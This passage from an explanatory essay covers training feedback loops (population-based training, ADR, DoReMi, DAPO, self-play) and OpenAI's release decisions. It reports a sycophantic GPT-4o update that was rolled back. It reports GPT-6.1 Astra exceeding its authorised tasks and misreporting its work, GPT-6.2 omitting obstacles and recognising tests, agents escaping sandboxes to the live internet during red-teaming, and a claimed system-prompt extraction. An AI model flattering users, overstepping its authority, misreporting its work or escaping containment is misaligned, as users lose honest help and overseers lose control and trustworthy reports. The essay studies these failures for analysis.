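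Population-based training produced cooperation even at an interval of one, so the cooperation must have another cause. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and is now getting the benefit. The team illustrates this with five agents that don't learn individually. After each step, the agent with the lowest reward copies the one with the highest. All five cooperate and earn 0 until agent 1 starts to defect. It earns 1/2, because it cooperated on the previous step, so agent 2 copies it. On the next step, agent 2 earns 1/2 and agent 1 earns −1/2.

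If we follow the example further, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the other three earn 0. The defectors start copying cooperators, and four steps later all five are cooperating again. Selection removes defection because it gives a higher payoff only once and then a lower one.

The correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. The team tested Q-learning, which here keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. It gave no weight to future rewards, yet it ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This required an artificial start, in which the agent had just cooperated and its data included one invented record of defecting and earning −1/2. From an ordinary start, it always learned to defect.

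### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. The program runs one copy of the environment for each learner and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves its score relative to the others. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy during that interval.

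In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped every failure in the Q-learning runs.

It did not work in the team's third experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put first, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. The team ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each and selected them by prediction accuracy every ten steps. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the user base and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those in the population caused more change than independent ones above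 60% accuracy and less change below it.

Context swapping had no significant effect on this drift. The technique relies on the copies staying similar, but they diverged as each set of users responded to what it had seen.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation with 100 seeds. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end, because the recommenders eventually became more accurate, and accurate recommendations reinforce existing tastes. They also point out that a learner eventually returns to each copy, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

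Their remedy changes the score used for selection. One version scores a recommender on how well it would have done if users' preferences had stayed as they were at the start, so it gets no credit for changing them. This reduced the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy or any change to the recommenders' gradient steps. Some drift remained, though. Even random recommendations changed the simulated users' tastes, because these users grow fonder of anything they see.

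### What a proof about the inner algorithm covers

With a discount factor of zero, REINFORCE gives no weight to later rewards. This follows from its formula and holds for every update that every member makes. But population-based training also changes a member's weights by copying them from another member, and the formula doesn't cover copying. The resulting agent can therefore behave as if it were optimizing for later rewards, even though no REINFORCE update rewarded it for doing so.

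Anyone who bases a safety claim on how a learner updates has to specify the boundary of the system, because a test of the inner algorithm alone would have passed the agents that later failed. A sweep that keeps one finished run selects only once, which leaves less room for this effect than hundreds of rounds of selection do. Selection by user feedback could have a similar effect if earlier models have already influenced the users.

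The experiments show that the effect is possible but not that it is common. The main test uses an agent with one adjustable parameter and was designed so that influencing the future would be rewarded. In Xu and colleagues' setup, the models' answers don't change the puzzles, so the population can't gain reward this way. The population is also small, and each member is changed at most once every 40 minutes.

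Choosing the interval between selections involves a tradeoff. Frequent selection led to more failures in Krueger's tests, and *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) links it to greediness, the method's tendency to favour members that are currently ahead over ones that would do better later. But if selection is rare, a diverging member like D wastes more computation before anything replaces it.

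## Data pipelines that respond to the model

Population-based training selects which sets of weights to keep. Other training programs change the weights only through the update rule, but select the training data based on the model's performance.

In most of the runs so far, the data stream was fixed. The batch at step 5,000 would have been the same whatever the weights had become by then, and when K2-Horizon's mixture changed between phases, its engineers made the change by hand. (OpenAI Five, which learned from its own games, was an exception.) Let w(t) be the weights at step t and d(t) the settings of the data pipeline, such as the mixture of text or the difficulty of the tasks. With a fixed stream, people choose every d(t) in advance and training computes only

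w(t+1) = U(w(t), d(t))

A responsive pipeline adds a second rule:

d(t+1) = G(d(t), score of w(t))

The two rules form a loop, so d(t) belongs to the state of the system, as the learning rate did in the worked example. A disturbance to the weights also changes the later data, and a checkpoint without d(t) isn't enough to resume the run. The pipeline boundary contains the whole loop, but the algorithm boundary assumes a fixed data stream and so contains only part of the loop. The algorithm boundary therefore treats a change in the data as an outside perturbation even when the weights caused it.

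### Widening the simulation around a robot hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a network to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand, while ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The network learned only in simulation, and no simulation matches a real hand exactly. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction, gravity and cube size between simulated attempts, in the hope that the real hand will fall within the variation. In an earlier OpenAI project, people chose the ranges for these properties manually and checked the results on the robot.

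Automatic domain randomization, or ADR, takes over that job. Each simulated property has a range, which starts as a single value. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a property at random and sets it to one end of its range, drawing the other properties at random from theirs.
2. It runs the network in that simulation and records the number of successes, such as completed face turns.
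3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is at least t(H), it moves the end outwards by Δ. If the average is at most t(L), it moves the end inwards by Δ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the upper limit of the gravity range is 10.0 m/s², Δ is 0.1, and the thresholds are 10 and 20 successes. An average of 24 successes raises the limit to 10.1, an average of 14 leaves it unchanged, and an average of 7 lowers it to 9.9. By the end of the actual training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

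The inward step lets the pipeline help repair the model. If something damaged the weights, the network would succeed less often, the ranges would narrow, and the network would relearn on easier simulations. This follows from the rule, but the paper's disturbance tests, such as disabling a joint of the hand, concern the finished network.

The team compared ADR with hand-chosen ranges on a simpler task, rotating a block to a series of target positions. Each attempt ended after at most 50 successes.

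| | Hand-chosen ranges | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 13.78 days | 13.76 days |
| Average successes in simulation | 42.5 | 40.5 |
| Average successes on the real hand, ten attempts | 2.7 | 13.3 |

The simulated test used the hand-chosen ranges, so one network had trained on those conditions. On the real hand, the network trained with ADR did about five times as well as that one.

ADR's ranges were wider than the hand-chosen ones, and they also grew gradually. To separate these two differences, Akkaya and colleagues trained four new networks from scratch, each on fixed ranges that ADR had reached at a different stage. In simulation, the ADR run reached good performance much sooner than all four, and the wider the fixed ranges, the longer training took. The team published this result as learning curves and didn't test these networks on the robot. The curves are good evidence that gradual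 widening speeds up learning, but the team only suspects that wide enough fixed ranges would prevent learning altogether.

The hand-chosen ranges in the comparison came from the earlier project, whose network had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. When the team put the same network back on the robot, it averaged 4.0, presumably because both the robot and the simulation had changed. In the earlier project, people had kept adjusting the ranges to suit the hardware, but this time they did not. ADR therefore replaced an outer loop of human tuning, and the results for hand-chosen ranges partly reflect the absence of that tuning.

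ADR made little difference to the camera system. After similar training times, the network that estimates the block's orientation had an error of 5.09° on real images when trained with ADR and 5.19° when trained with hand-chosen ranges.

ADR was also only one of the causes of the Rubik's cube result. In matched runs of about two weeks, a network trained with ADR averaged 3.8 successes on the real hand, compared with 1.8 for one trained with hand-chosen ranges, and neither got through half of a full scramble. The best network averaged 26.8 and completed the scramble in two of ten attempts, but it had trained for months at a larger scale while the team changed the simulation, the network, the hyperparameters and ADR itself. When the team continued from an old checkpoint, they loaded ADR's ranges along with the weights.

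### Reweighting text with a small model

A language model learns from many kinds of text, and someone has to decide how much of each to include. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, let two small models settle the shares:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, while raising the weight of any domain where it lags behind the reference.
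3. Average the weights over the proxy's training and use them as fixed shares for a large model.

In step 2, the program first computes the excess loss of each domain i, which is the average over its tokens of

max(loss of proxy − loss of reference, 0)

It then updates the domain's weight α(i) and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1:

α(i) ← α(i) × exp(excess loss of i)

The update also blends in 0.1% of an equal mixture, so no weight reaches zero. Suppose two domains each have half the weight, with excess losses of 0.2 and 0. One update raises the first domain's weight to 55%, and ten updates with the same losses would raise it to 88%. In practice, its excess loss should shrink as the proxy improves on that domain, which slows the change.

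The method uses a reference model because a high loss alone may only mean that the text is hard for any model to predict. The large model did worse when the team chose domains by the proxy model's loss alone or by the reference model's loss alone.

DoReMi's feedback loop runs only while the proxy model trains. The large model then trains on a fixed data mixture, which DoReMi would not adjust if the model fell behind on some domain. DoReMi's work is finished before the large run starts, like the short test runs used to choose a learning rate.

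In experiments on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains, the proxy had 280 million weights and the large model had 8 billion. DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 11% to 0.4%. The large model's accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture, and it reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its loss was lower in all 22 domains, including those whose share DoReMi had cut. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one.

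Xie and colleagues also trained main models of the same size as the proxy, which allows a comparison between moving and fixed weights. The table shows the average loss across the 22 domains.

| | 280 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 2.32 | 1.87 |
| Moving weights (the proxy) | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Fixed shares averaged from the proxy | 2.13 | 1.83 |

At both sizes, the main model, trained with fixed domain weights, did better than the proxy model, whose domain weights changed during training. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy did even worse than a model trained on the default data mixture. However, the two models also apply the weights differently. The proxy samples equally from every domain and multiplies each domain's loss by its weight, while the main model sees more text from the domains with higher weights. The researchers suspect that this difference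 explains the proxy's poor results.

The mixture DoReMi chooses also depends on its setup. With a proxy of 1 billion weights, the domain whose share grew most was a different collection of web pages, and the 8-billion-weight model trained on the resulting mixture had an average loss of 1.54, compared with 1.40 using the smaller proxy and 1.64 using the default mixture. On GLaM, a dataset with only eight domains, the mixture from one round of DoReMi performed only as well as equal shares. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, produced one that performed as well as shares people had tuned on the test tasks.

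### Mixtures that change during the run

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing gains of this kind. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested several mixing methods, including DoReMi, on models with 160 million weights and six combinations of text sources. None consistently beat giving every source an equal share, and each existing method did worse than equal shares on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The original experiment differed in that it used a much larger model, more domains and an unequal default mixture. The *Aioli* findings do fit the GLaM result, which also involved few domains and a comparison with equal shares.

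Chen and colleagues explain the failures by writing the methods in a common form. The methods that adjust shares during training all assume that the loss on source i falls according to

L(i, t+1) = L(i, t) − Σ A(i, j) p(j)

where p(j) is the share of source j and A(i, j) measures how much training on j helps with i. This form fits real training runs well, but the methods often get the values of A wrong. DoReMi, for instance, sets A(i, j) to zero whenever i and j differ, as if practice on one source never helped with another.

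Their own method, Aioli, estimates A from the losses of the current run and keeps adjusting the shares. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average. To test what the adjusting adds, they learned shares from short runs, then trained full runs with those shares either fixed or as a starting point for Aioli. Adjusting helped in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average. So adjusting the mixture during training can beat keeping it fixed, at least on small models and when the fixed mixture comes from runs that were too short.

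Earlier methods for adjusting the data mixture were unstable and slow to converge, so *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) replaces the single value for each domain's share of the data with a probability distribution over possible shares.

*Olmix* (2026) studies how to update a data mixture when its list of text collections changes. A program sets each collection's share of the mixture, but people decide which collections it can choose from, and they keep adding, removing and splitting them while a model is in development. The old shares then no longer fit the new list. Over five such changes, reusing past shares performed as well as recomputing the whole mixture, with 74% less compute.

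### Dropping problems that give no gradient

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, some of the data may teach the model nothing at its current level. A method called GRPO has the model answer each problem several times and compares the answers with one another. In the version used by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The advantage of answer i determines how strongly the update makes that answer more or less likely:

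A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r(i) is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. For a group of eight, the advantages are:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no gradient. A model that solves a problem with probability p produces such a group with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.8% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99. As the model improves, a growing share of each batch contributes nothing to training.

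DAPO's remedy is dynamic sampling, which discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and keeps drawing problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model solves some of the time. If a disturbance made the model sometimes fail problems it had always solved, those problems would pass the filter again. But if the disturbance left the model unable to solve any problem, no group would pass and the program would never make another update.

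Yu and colleagues added their techniques one at a time to GRPO, using groups of 16 and a model with 32 billion weights. Four other changes raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 42. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50. That was the largest single gain, but the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the techniques were added, as it did for the changes to Muon in AlgoPerf. The team ran the test 32 times for each model, which averages out random variation in the answers but not between training runs.

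Later results are mixed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) used groups of eight and found that dynamic sampling raised the training objective without improving accuracy. It is only a loose replication, because the filter it describes removes individual correct answers instead of whole problems. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a paper on judging image quality, 15.75% of groups gave no gradient without resampling. Resampling removed all of these groups and slightly improved results on nearly every dataset. But the model had to generate 1.87 times as many answers, which made each pass through the data about 40% longer, and the team went back to GRPO.

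Yu and colleagues reported that dynamic sampling reached the same performance faster, because training needed fewer steps. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) concludes that it makes training more stable and more accurate but less efficient. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a step. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that published step counts usually cover only the updates, and that the rounds of sampling can be several times as many. It also calculates the cost of generating answers one by one until a problem has at least one right and one wrong:

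expected answers = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

This is 3 when p is 0.5, about 10 when p is 0.1 and about 100 when p is 0.01. DAPO avoids some of this sampling by dropping a problem after one uniform group and moving to another problem.

### Tasks that the model sets itself

All three mechanisms choose among conditions, texts or problems that people supplied, but several projects in 2025 had the model write its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes a task, an environment checks that it is valid, and the same model then tries to solve it. The model earns a reward for both roles, and the proposer's reward favours tasks that are difficult but learnable. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses a similar pair of roles, in which a "Challenger" learns to make its prompts harder as the "Solver" improves.

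The model's weights are now part of the data pipeline that trains them. Disturbing those weights changes both the model's answers and the next tasks, so the system has lower duality than one in which a separate program picks the problems.

Such a loop relies on its answer checks to stay on course. *SPELL* (2025), which extends self-play to long documents, describes several options. Some systems run code, which provides a check that the model's opinion can't change. Others use tests the model wrote, its own judgement, or agreement among its answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses agreement for arithmetic and the proposer's own tests for programming. Relying on agreement is risky because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. People still make some of the choices here too. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, they set the topic the proposer may ask about.

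### Faster arrival or a different end state

Simple arithmetic suggests that dynamic sampling mainly speeds up training. Suppose 40% of the groups in an ordinary batch have no gradient. The average gradient is then 60% as long as it would be without them, but it points the same way on average, apart from small differences in how the loss weighs long answers. AdamW mostly cancels changes in gradient length. The filter puts more useful problems in each batch, which reduces the noise in each step.

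This argument fails if the loss contains other terms. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which applies even to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, so dropping those groups changes the balance between reward and penalty. DAPO leaves out the penalty. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) kept such terms in some of its tests and found that filtering reduced instability on hard problems but did not eliminate it. Removing the extra terms worked best on those problems.

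It takes long runs to tell speed from destination. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted curves to experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the formula:

r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r₀ is the starting score, C is the compute used, A is the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. For example, two recipes might both start at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1, but have C_mid at 1,000 and 2,000 hours. After 1,000 hours they would score 40% and 33%, which looks like a real difference in quality, but after 100,000 hours they would score 59.6% and 59.2%.

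The study found that a curriculum, a rule for which problems to train on and when, mostly changes efficiency and barely changes the performance ceiling. It also found that different recipes can have different ceilings, so the finding about curricula may not hold for every pipeline. DAPO's gain from 42 to 50 could come from a higher ceiling or from faster progress towards the same one.

Reweighting is different because the shares are part of the loss. For example, suppose a model has one weight x and trains on two domains with losses x² and (x − 1)². With equal shares, training ends at x = 0.5. Suppose the shares instead follow DoReMi's rule during training, with a reference model at x = 0.2, whose losses are 0.04 and 0.64. At x = 0.5, the excess losses are 0.21 and 0, so the first domain gains weight and x falls. If x adjusts quickly, the loop settles at 0.2, with shares of 80% and 20%. A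 reference at 0.7 would bring x to 0.7 instead, so choosing a different reference retargets the system without changing the update rule. In this example, helping one domain always hurts the other. DoReMi's large model improved on all 22 domains, so a real network has more room for gains that don't depend on the reference.

A loop may also never settle. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (2020), a model changes its own data so strongly that repeated retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is sure to reach a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is bowl-shaped throughout. A neural network's loss does not have this shape. ADR guards against constant reversals by making no change when a score falls between its two thresholds.

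### Who sets the thresholds

In ADR, people set the two thresholds, the step size and the list of properties to vary. With a fixed training budget, the thresholds affect how wide the ranges get as well as how fast they widen, though with unlimited time they might affect only the pace. Wider ranges appear to help, since the network averaged 1.4, 3.2 and then 13.3 successes on the real hand at three stages of the same ADR run as the ranges grew, although it had also trained for longer each time. A cautious threshold could therefore leave the team with a robot that performs worse when training ends.

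DoReMi has no threshold for adding or dropping a domain, but people define the domains and choose the reference model, the size of the proxy model and the step size. Xie and colleagues did not tune the step size much. The size of the proxy model mattered a good deal.

DAPO filters out a problem when the model's sampled answers are all wrong or all right, because the gradient vanishes in both cases. People choose the number of answers in each group, though, and this affects how often a problem is filtered out. A problem that the model solves nine times out of ten is filtered out 43% of the time with groups of eight, but only 19% of the time with groups of 16. An engineer who doubles the group size to reduce noise therefore also changes which problems the model continues to train on.

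## Release decisions and pauses at OpenAI

People influence what a model practises on when they set a group size, and they also decide which trained model the public gets. Two of these release decisions at OpenAI are unusually well documented. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release.

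### A new reward signal for GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses and then apply reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves at the end of training.

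The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

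A small example shows how a change of weights can do this. Let s be how agreeable the model is. Suppose the primary signal is −s², which is highest at 0, and user approval is −(s − 1)², which is highest at 1. If approval has weight w, the total reward is

R(s) = −(1 − w) s² − w (s − 1)²

This is highest at s = w. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore moves the value of s where training ends from 0.1 to 0.4, without changing the update rule.

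A few days before that account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a simpler explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The flattery may have come from the system prompt as well as the weights. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It reportedly included an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe". If the claim is right, some of the flattery came from instructions that engineers could change without any training.

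### How the A/B test chose HH

OpenAI released this model to hundreds of millions of people because it had performed best in a selection process. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes that process, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. A version called HH stood out. Four employees said that users liked its answers better and returned to ChatGPT on more days.

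HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised the user too much.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the warning would then have been more specific than OpenAI described.

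OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the conflicting impressions of experienced testers. It went with the test results and later called this "the wrong call".

User approval was part of HH's training reward and also helped decide its A/B test. In the example above, models trained with w at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 have approval scores of −0.81, −0.64 and −0.36. The third model would win an A/B test based on approval, even though the first is best on the primary signal. A larger validation sample reduces the chance that a seed wins a sweep by luck, but testing on more users here would only make the wrong model more certain to win.

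### Withdrawing HH and returning to GG

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about its flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour wasn't good enough. Engineers changed the system prompt that night and started replacing the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI calls this a rollback, meaning that it put an older model back into service rather than resuming training from an older checkpoint.

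The older model, GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as sycophantic. The company kept GG because returning to an even earlier model would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Memory³'s engineers had a similar problem when they restarted from the latest checkpoint, which probably already contained the fault.

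The withdrawal quickly removed the worst behaviour, but it is hard to credit the organisation alone. Its tests had not stopped HH, and its managers had approved it. The information that changed the managers' minds came largely from users, who are outside even the organisation boundary. The managers still had to decide to withdraw HH, because complaints alone could not remove it.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

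### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, each time after its models gained access to outside systems they were not supposed to reach. The first pause also followed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking skills.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run remained on hold while researchers tested the models' behaviour and the new safeguards in smaller runs. According to Fortune (2026), other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it monitors.

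A pause alone needn't change where training ends up, any more than a restart after a hardware fault does. But OpenAI also said it was adding honesty training and improving its reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, so that they would detect and discourage more unsafe behaviour. These changes can alter where training ends up, as the thumbs-up signal did for GPT-4o.

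The monitoring system's software inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The pipeline boundary therefore covers detection, but including the decision to pause requires the organisation boundary.

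This human step can be slow. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the September incident, the monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. This delay may not have broken the 30-minute rule, which covers only the highest-priority alerts.

The September pause was wider than the August one, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by the most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, including reaching the live internet, and engineers fixed the weaknesses they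 had used.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

We know from this that training restarted under tighter security. Whether the resumed runs led to better-behaved models is a separate matter.

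### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the model's release to add safety testing. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either staying within its authorisation or telling users about its work.

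Mint reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The two could conflict because a model that keeps looking for ways past an obstacle may find one that its user wouldn't have allowed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says the gains did not outweigh the failures.

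This decision was the opposite of the one about HH. It is consistent with the rule OpenAI adopted in 2025, but the rule may not have been the reason for it. An agent that exceeds its authority can do more immediate damage than a flattering chatbot, and Rai notes that the company was already under scrutiny over its models' behaviour in testing.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog review by thezvi, quotes the safety report OpenAI published with the model. According to the report, GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Jain had cited two faults in GPT-6.1 as reasons for shelving it, and one was poor communication about its work.

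OpenAI released a model that was worse at one form of honest reporting than GPT-6, which customers already had. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1, because the quoted comparison is only with GPT-6. Without results for all three models on the same test, we can't tell whether OpenAI mostly repaired the fault or accepted more of it.

The tests may also be getting less reliable. According to the safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. thezvi argues that evaluations therefore become more misleading over time, so an unchanged score means the developer is losing ground. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, release tests will favour good behaviour in tests, and the model could behave worse elsewhere.

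Some evidence suggests a change in how far the model goes without permission. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a developer guide, which says that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The guide also suggests instructions to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working. Developers who use these instructions take over part of the decision about when the model should continue and when it should be cautious.

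### The same decisions under two boundaries

| Event | Algorithm boundary | Organisation boundary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds the thumbs-up signal | an outside change to the loss | the system's own behaviour |
| OpenAI withdraws HH | no effect on the completed training | a correction prompted from outside |
| OpenAI pauses training | a perturbation | possibly a correction |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 | no effect on the completed training | the rejection of an unacceptable result |

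The narrow reading leaves out most of what matters to users. HH's update rule worked correctly, since it made highly rewarded responses more likely, and no amount of robustness in training would have prevented the flattery.

The wide reading, which treats OpenAI itself as an optimizing system, has a different problem. "Correction" is only meaningful if we can identify the organisation's target without looking at its decisions. If the target is whatever OpenAI is willing to release, every released model meets it and every cancelled model misses it, so no release decision could count against the claim that OpenAI is an optimizing system.

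The Model Spec is a better candidate for the target, because it discouraged sycophancy before HH existed. By that standard, HH missed the target, and withdrawing it partly returned OpenAI to it. A critic quoted by Fortune in 2025 made a similar point, calling it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals so clearly different from those the company wanted. This criticism assumes that OpenAI's aim stayed the same and that the company failed to achieve it.

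### Whether OpenAI's aims stay the same

The best evidence that OpenAI has a stable aim is that it has repeatedly given things up to pursue that aim. It withdrew a model that had won its A/B test, delayed its largest training run and shelved a model that was better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI has also committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and cites the August pause as an example of doing so.

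Some of OpenAI's other decisions are harder to reconcile with a fixed aim. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold. By mid-October, Altman was saying that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over what he called the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

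Within six months, public complaints about flattery therefore helped make the model less agreeable, and complaints about coldness helped make it friendlier.

These reversals could still come from a system with one target, such as a product that attracts as many users as possible while keeping harm below some limit. HH would have been on one side of that target and GPT-5 on the other. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI's search for the best setting in roughly this way. On this reading, competition should affect how hard the company works to gain users, but not its limit on harm.

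OpenAI has measured something close to that limit. After GPT-5's release, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same measurements from before GPT-5 and after the October changes would help show whether the company held harm steady while it pursued growth. They would need careful interpretation, since many users may have had such symptoms before they used ChatGPT.

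The 2026 pauses are a weak test of the limit because the pressures on OpenAI had changed. Rai reports that Altman and Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development that September. A company that pauses probably falls less far behind when its rivals are also talking about slowing down. It would be more informative to see OpenAI reject a model for the same faults while a competitor was about to release a better one.

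The record so far supports a fairly modest version of the wide reading. OpenAI can reverse a conspicuous failure within days and will sometimes make large sacrifices to prevent another, but the standard it returns to seems to depend partly on its users and competitors. If so, groups outside OpenAI help set the target, which is one reason some theories treat the optimizing process as larger than any single company.

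## AI agents that run and repair training

At companies that train models, software is taking over more of the engineers' work. The monitors for K2-Horizon and the Aurora job followed fixed rules, and people handled the cases those rules didn't cover. A language model can read a training log and choose a response that no rule specifies, so it may be able to handle some of those cases too.

*Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) describes a tool that lets a person or a language-model agent change a training run while it proceeds. A server reports losses and gradient sizes during training and accepts commands to change the learning rate, load an earlier checkpoint, reset part of the network or replace the training data. The training program applies each command at its next opportunity between steps, so nobody has to stop and resubmit the job.

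### An agent that sets the learning rate

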